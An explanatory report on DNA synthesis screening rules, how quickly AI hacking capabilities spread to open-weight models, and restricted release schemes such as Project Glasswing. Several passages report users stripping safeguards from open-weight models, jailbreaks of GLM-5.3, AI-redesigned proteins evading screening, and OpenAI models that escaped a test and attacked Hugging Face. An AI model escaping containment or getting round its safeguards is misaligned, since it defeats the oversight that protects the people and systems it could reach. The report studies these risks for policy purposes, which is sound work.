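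Nobody found a way in time to share the details with only selected readers. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers and health officials qualified, and then stop them all from passing the details on. American export rules exempted research meant for open publication, so a paper with secret parts might have needed a licence before foreign scientists could read it. Countries such as Indonesia had supplied virus samples, and a World Health Organization (WHO) agreement reached months earlier had promised them a share in the benefits. In February 2012 a WHO meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

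The board partly reversed its decision in March after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka's paper appear, and by 12 votes to 6 to release Fouchier's after some clarifications. Members had concluded that the details were less useful to an attacker, and more useful to people tracking the virus, than they had first thought. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence, much as American officials had once required for encryption code. Both papers were published by June.

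By the time the board first read the papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The board was asking officials to invent a worldwide system of vetted access within a few weeks.

### How suppliers check an order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T, so a computer can compare an order with known genes much as plagiarism software compares essays. This *sequence screening* looks for close matches to regulated pathogens and toxins, both in the DNA and in the proteins it would produce. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. In *customer screening*, the supplier confirms the buyer's identity and institution, checks sanctions lists, and asks anyone who orders a regulated sequence what it is for.

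Genetic similarity is an imperfect guide to danger, because harmless organisms share many genes with their harmful relatives. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, give the example of a 2004 US law that made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus covered any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably includes the one in the smallpox vaccine.

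False alarms are the main expense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, of which one is malicious, and its software flags that order and 1% of the harmless ones. An expert would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. At an hour each, this would take about half a year of full-time work. Suppliers told the US government in 2020 that screening was taking up a larger share of their costs, because DNA kept getting cheaper while experts remained as expensive as before.

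Customers also worry about secrecy, since an order can reveal what a drug company is working on. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps orders private and prevents anyone from using the list to choose something dangerous to make.

### From voluntary standards to a condition of funding

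Suppliers began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed that they could recreate poliovirus from its published sequence without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company name, had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common checks. They feared a disaster and wanted to prevent badly written laws. London's stationers had similarly asked for printing controls that suited their own trade.

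The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 a group of mostly German firms prepared a code under which experts would review suspicious matches. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a cheaper method without expert review, in which software would check orders against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method would miss too much, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose standard kept human review.

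The US health department published its own guidance in October 2010. It recommended that suppliers of double-stranded DNA verify their customers and check orders for stretches of 200 or more letters whose closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. The guidance was voluntary, even for federally funded laboratories. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers followed it, and some companies complained that it was less strict than their existing practices.

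In 2023 the department extended the guidance to RNA, makers of synthesis equipment and sequences as short as 50 letters. OSTP, the White House science office, then tied the rules to federal research funding. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers who declared that they screened. After complaints from scientists and companies, the final version covered only those genes of regulated organisms known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

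This framework barely took effect. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, he signed another order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that he also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

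### The law in late 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, a certified supplier must:

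- screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report suspicious orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers certified their own compliance. NIST will now test them and the screening software with mock attacks. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

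| Place | Rule on screening | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their business |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; it would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |

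An American company that sells only to private customers therefore has no general duty to screen. It can still break the law by sending certain regulated sequences to someone without authorisation, or by exporting them without a licence.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the European proposal includes audits by national governments and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. The proposal also covers machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. A New Zealand bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over an unrelated argument about genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium.

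The American policy could disappear as easily as the last one, since a future president can revise it without Congress. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would instead require the Commerce Department to write rules for the whole market. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and major suppliers also support legislation. If neither this bill nor a similar one in the House passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

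### How well screening works

The best-known test of the software appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues used AI design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, intended to differ in sequence but keep the same structure, and so probably the same function. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the sequences.

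The team handled the discovery like a flaw in computer software, warning suppliers privately and publishing only after a patch was ready. The patched programs caught the great majority of the versions most likely to work but missed a few. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study cannot show how many would have been dangerous.

*Science* also accepted selective sharing, which nobody had managed to arrange for the H5N1 papers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and code and releases them to applicants it has vetted. This was probably easier to arrange because the researchers planned it before publishing and relatively few people needed the withheld material.

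*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), tested four patched programs on much shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces of 50 letters without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Independent tests would be more convincing, because several of the researchers work for organisations that make screening software or sell DNA. *ADAPT* adds, as another reason for cautious optimism, that the first viruses with entirely AI-generated genomes, which infect only bacteria, still resembled natural ones closely enough for ordinary screening to detect them.

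Suppliers have done much worse than their software. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that better checks would have stopped, including 12 of the 13 in the industry consortium. A company's voluntary promise to screen is evidently a poor predictor of what it will catch, which is a good argument for NIST's mock attacks.

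Comparing orders with known sequences will also become less useful as designed proteins differ more from natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep pandemic viruses out of most people's reach for many years, but that protein design will gradually weaken it. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's attempt to mark AI-designed proteins with a hidden signature that suppliers could look for. A signature would help suppliers recognise designs from cooperating companies, but an order without one could still be dangerous.

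### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

Zakaria and colleagues cite an IBBIS count of more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which visibly screen orders. The count probably exaggerates the gap in screening, because most of the largest suppliers screen and others may do so without advertising it. But African researchers told IBBIS that the companies they used did little or no screening, largely because few African countries have clear rules.

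Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit that funds work on screening, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also sets a target of 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting that target would still leave gaps if suppliers only refused orders. If each supplier independently had a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, a buyer who tried ten suppliers would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding one that filled it. But if the first supplier to refuse also alerted the police, the buyer would have only a 10% chance of getting the DNA before anyone raised the alarm. Reporting therefore matters at least as much as refusing, provided that somebody follows up the reports.

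Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to lead foreign suppliers to screen their orders, because they would have to do so to sell to buyers in the United States, who account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate suits a law covering the whole American market better than the November policy, which leaves out private buyers.

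Cost, however, discourages screening. A company that does not screen can charge less and deliver sooner, and it attracts the customers whom careful suppliers turn away. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that suppliers pay for screening while everyone benefits from the security, so even companies that believe in screening have a reason to cut back. The 2009 dispute shows how quickly this can happen, although public criticism stopped it that time.

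Screening is harder for benchtop synthesisers because these machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and no supplier sees the order. The November policy requires new machines sold to federally funded researchers to run only jobs that a verified screening program has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. The machine itself must then enforce the screening, and its owner has far more time and privacy to tamper with it than a customer has to tamper with a supplier's computers.

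It also does not require anything to be done about machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned that people could misuse these older machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. American machine guns made before 1986 stayed in circulation under a similar exception, but they were all on a federal register. Joshua and colleagues say they know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

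In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed not only screening orders but also licensing DNA synthesis machines and the chemicals they use. The machines are useless without the chemicals, so chemical sellers could become another control point. But licensing would burden many more purchases, and it would work only if the chemicals remained hard to get elsewhere.

### Delay and unequal access

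Most researchers never order anything dangerous, but screening still takes their time and adds paperwork. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, some respondents warned that broader rules would burden scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supports the new policy, expects it to create a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. Because one violation can hurt a whole university, administrators have reason to be stricter than the rules require.

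Supporters reply that good software removes most of the delay. SecureDNA is free and automatic, and IBBIS offers another free program, the Common Mechanism. The British guidance lets suppliers reuse a customer's details for repeat orders and asks for an update every 18 months. These measures should make ordinary orders almost as quick as before. They help less when a laboratory studies regulated pathogens, because somebody still has to judge whether its reasons are good, and that has always taken the most work.

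Small companies have a related complaint that strict rules may protect large suppliers from competition, because large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this risk. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule protects firms that already screen from rivals that do not. The same rule could have both effects. Free software and public NIST standards would reduce the advantage of size, but a small firm would still need someone who can interpret a doubtful match.

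Screening puts scientists outside well-known institutions at the greatest disadvantage. Since 2017 the industry consortium's standard has reserved sequences from regulated pathogens for government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and companies doing legitimate research. An amateur biologist has little chance of qualifying, and a researcher at an obscure college in a poor country may struggle to prove the college is genuine. The 2010 American guidance suggested that people without an institution or publications could provide references instead. But officials rejected a proposed appeals process, saying companies were already free to refuse any order.

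That answer made some sense when screening was voluntary and a rejected customer could try another supplier. It is weaker now that the government decides which suppliers funded scientists can use, and those suppliers may report a refusal directly to the FBI. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that countries without rules begin with basic checks and add stricter ones later, so that local suppliers are not driven out of the system at the start. This would help the suppliers, but a scientist they wrongly refuse would still need somewhere to appeal.

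## How quickly AI capabilities spread beyond their first developers

A DNA company can refuse an order because the customer needs a physical product, but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The file contains the model's *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight model*. In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually matched private ones from two to seven months earlier, so a dangerous ability in a private model may soon be available to anyone.

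### Training a model and running one

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but running the finished model is cheap by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a private model from the American company Anthropic. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

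The largest open-weight models still need powerful servers, but people can rent these by the hour. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of an ordinary laptop.

Robichaud's comparison of computing power with fissile material fits training AI models better than running them. Only a few large data centres can train a frontier model, so governments can watch them much as inspectors watch enrichment plants. The comparison is weaker once a model is trained, because copying the model costs almost nothing, whereas each new bomb needs more fissile material.

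### Routes out of the laboratory

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities most completely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, it also published a technical report and some of its software for running large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Competitors could also learn from its methods. AISI points out that a developer can never take back such a release. The developer cannot monitor or ban users, who can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

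Other developers can also work out a method for themselves, and knowing that it is possible helps a great deal, as it did with the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, but kept the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, and explained how it had trained the model.

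A cheaper shortcut is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of doing this secretly and said the copies matched the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.1.

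The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since a developer can copy only the answers it gets, and American companies' services refuse many hacking requests. If this explanation is right, those refusals make hacking skills harder to copy as well as harder to misuse.

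Weights and methods can also leak. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Staff can legally take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023. California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor. Nobody has good figures for how much theft or staff movement speeds up the spread.

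### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities would spread even if nobody published, copied or stole anything. In their model, i dollars buy a certain amount of computing, and algorithms turn that computing into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h describes how much computing the money buys, and f_a describes how well the algorithms use it. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys better performance (the *performance effect*), so the biggest spenders can stay ahead and are usually the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

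Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold each year. The rate is only an illustration.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original $100 million model | What $100 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million of training |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million of training |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion of training |
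| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion of training |

Actual costs have fallen at a similar or faster rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the computing a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cost of that performance falls about fourfold a year.

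But Ho and colleagues' halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so after four years the $100 million capability could cost as little as $32,000 or as much as $2.3 million.

In the threefold example, a developer with $1 million to spend stays about 4.2 years behind one with $100 million. The gap widens if the leaders raise their budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that cost doubles each year while the small developer's budget stays the same, the lag grows by more than seven months a year.

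The public can get a model much sooner than falling training costs alone would allow, because it takes only one rich developer publishing its weights to give everyone else the model. Someone with $1,000 can have the model once a company that can afford the training gives it away, even if training still costs far more than $1,000. Public access therefore depends far more on the decisions of a handful of well-funded companies than on the falling cost of training.

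Leaders can also lose their advantage when better performance stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now brings little improvement. The same may be true of some kinds of harm, since a criminal attacking a badly protected hospital has little use for a better model than the attack requires.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the richest developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need little computing to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The developers who spend the most may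 therefore not be the first to develop every dangerous capability.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best private ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

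The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6 at hacking and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, just before Moonshot published the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

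| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | not given |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the one complete attack shows only that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly protected networks. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on the browser test alone, so it is quite uncertain.

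The gap was smaller in another test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used long hacking scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Private models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved some by the summer, though less reliably than the best private models.

AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that two private models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai in August nearly settled the question. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside measurements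 roughly agree. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best private models of about March or April.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Barry's index combines several tests, so it is a better guide to the overall lag.

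Open-weight models have sometimes trailed by less in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the day each model's weights became public with the day a private model available to the public first reached the same score.

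| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag shows no steady trend across these five releases. It is shortest at release, then grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, had reached 93 days.

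These comparisons leave out the time that companies keep models to themselves, as Raschka acknowledges. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The public may therefore be much further behind the best private models than Raschka's figures suggest.

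### Chips, secrecy and missing training data

Limited access to chips probably slows new developers more than anything else. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend these controls to almost the whole world with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful private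 models, but exempted open-weight ones.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The chip controls on China remained, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

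Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The United States responded with a rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

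*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. That would slow the spread considerably, but enforcement is difficult. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The controls also don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

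When chips are scarce, developers have a reason to use them more efficiently. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from the same computing power. It has published the design, so other developers can use it too.

Most American companies are more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the details of its training method. Even developers who publish weights, which let others run a model, usually withhold some of the information needed to build the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

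A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on all the data. The released version failed twice as often, but the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the model's general improvement far outweighed the cut. Attackers could also download a rival model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7%.

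Removing data may work better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such text, although they could use the information if someone included it in a question. Hacking ability is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

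Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Axios reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety while selected security partners used the model. The precautions seem to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

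The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that cyberattacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to private ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but used no new methods. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

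Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures do not separate those involving open models from those involving private ones.

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent misuse, but it can help the developer detect it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could detect them because they ran through its own service, whereas a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded.

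Woodward and Rogoyski share the NCSC's view of the defences. They found that AI-assisted attackers had relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and software that had not been updated. In an October 2026 experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Users who followed the NCSC's advice and installed every update promptly would still have been exposed, so software makers would have to close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

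Defenders can use the same models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help fight off a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

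Some supporters of open models have also begun to worry. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in what people called "Black October". He took the strain on security teams as a sign that they were responding, and expected the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. More discoveries can mean that defenders are finding flaws first, though somebody still has to repair each affected system.

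## Restricted release of AI models and the June 2026 export order

A developer can limit who uses a model that runs on its own computers, or switch it off, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to their best hacking models before anyone else. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, and the company switched both off worldwide for nearly three weeks.

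### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether extremists could adapt it.

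Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Either way, staged release could only delay OpenAI's loss of control over the model.

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, but let approved customers use it over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. The developer lets people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that did not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers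 and refuse those who wanted diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls, such as keeping the weights secret, stop users from removing the use controls.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute, because any amount of technical knowledge that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and had a working chatbot. A company that runs the model itself can watch how people use it, ban some of them, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. It can also charge for every use, and Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's motives for releasing GPT-3 this way were partly commercial.

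| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Finished results | Receive a patch or a warning, without being able to instruct the model | Mythos 5 inside Anthropic's code-scanning tool |
| Public service with safeguards | Ask anything, though the service refuses some requests or passes them to a weaker model | Fable 5 |
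| Vetted access | Make some of the requests that the public service blocks, for approved work | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Open weights | Run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards | GLM-5.3 |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before other developers had similar models.

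After about six weeks, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a total of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But by 22 May Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

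In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures whose details it would not release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He is probably wrong about that, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured an unusually large jump in the model's hacking ability. His complaint about repairs is better founded, although many of the reports were only weeks old. Companies that used a weaker public model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could fix their own code, whereas Anthropic had to persuade volunteers to fix theirs. For open-source software, the shortage of people to make repairs mattered more than access to the best model.

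In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

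This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Many applicants had been lobbying the company for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* noted that even ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly still negotiating its terms.

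Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that could build complete exploits in the same way, arrived in August, four months after Glasswing began. The first 50 or so partners got most of that head start, and the organisations that joined in June got about two months.

### One model under two names

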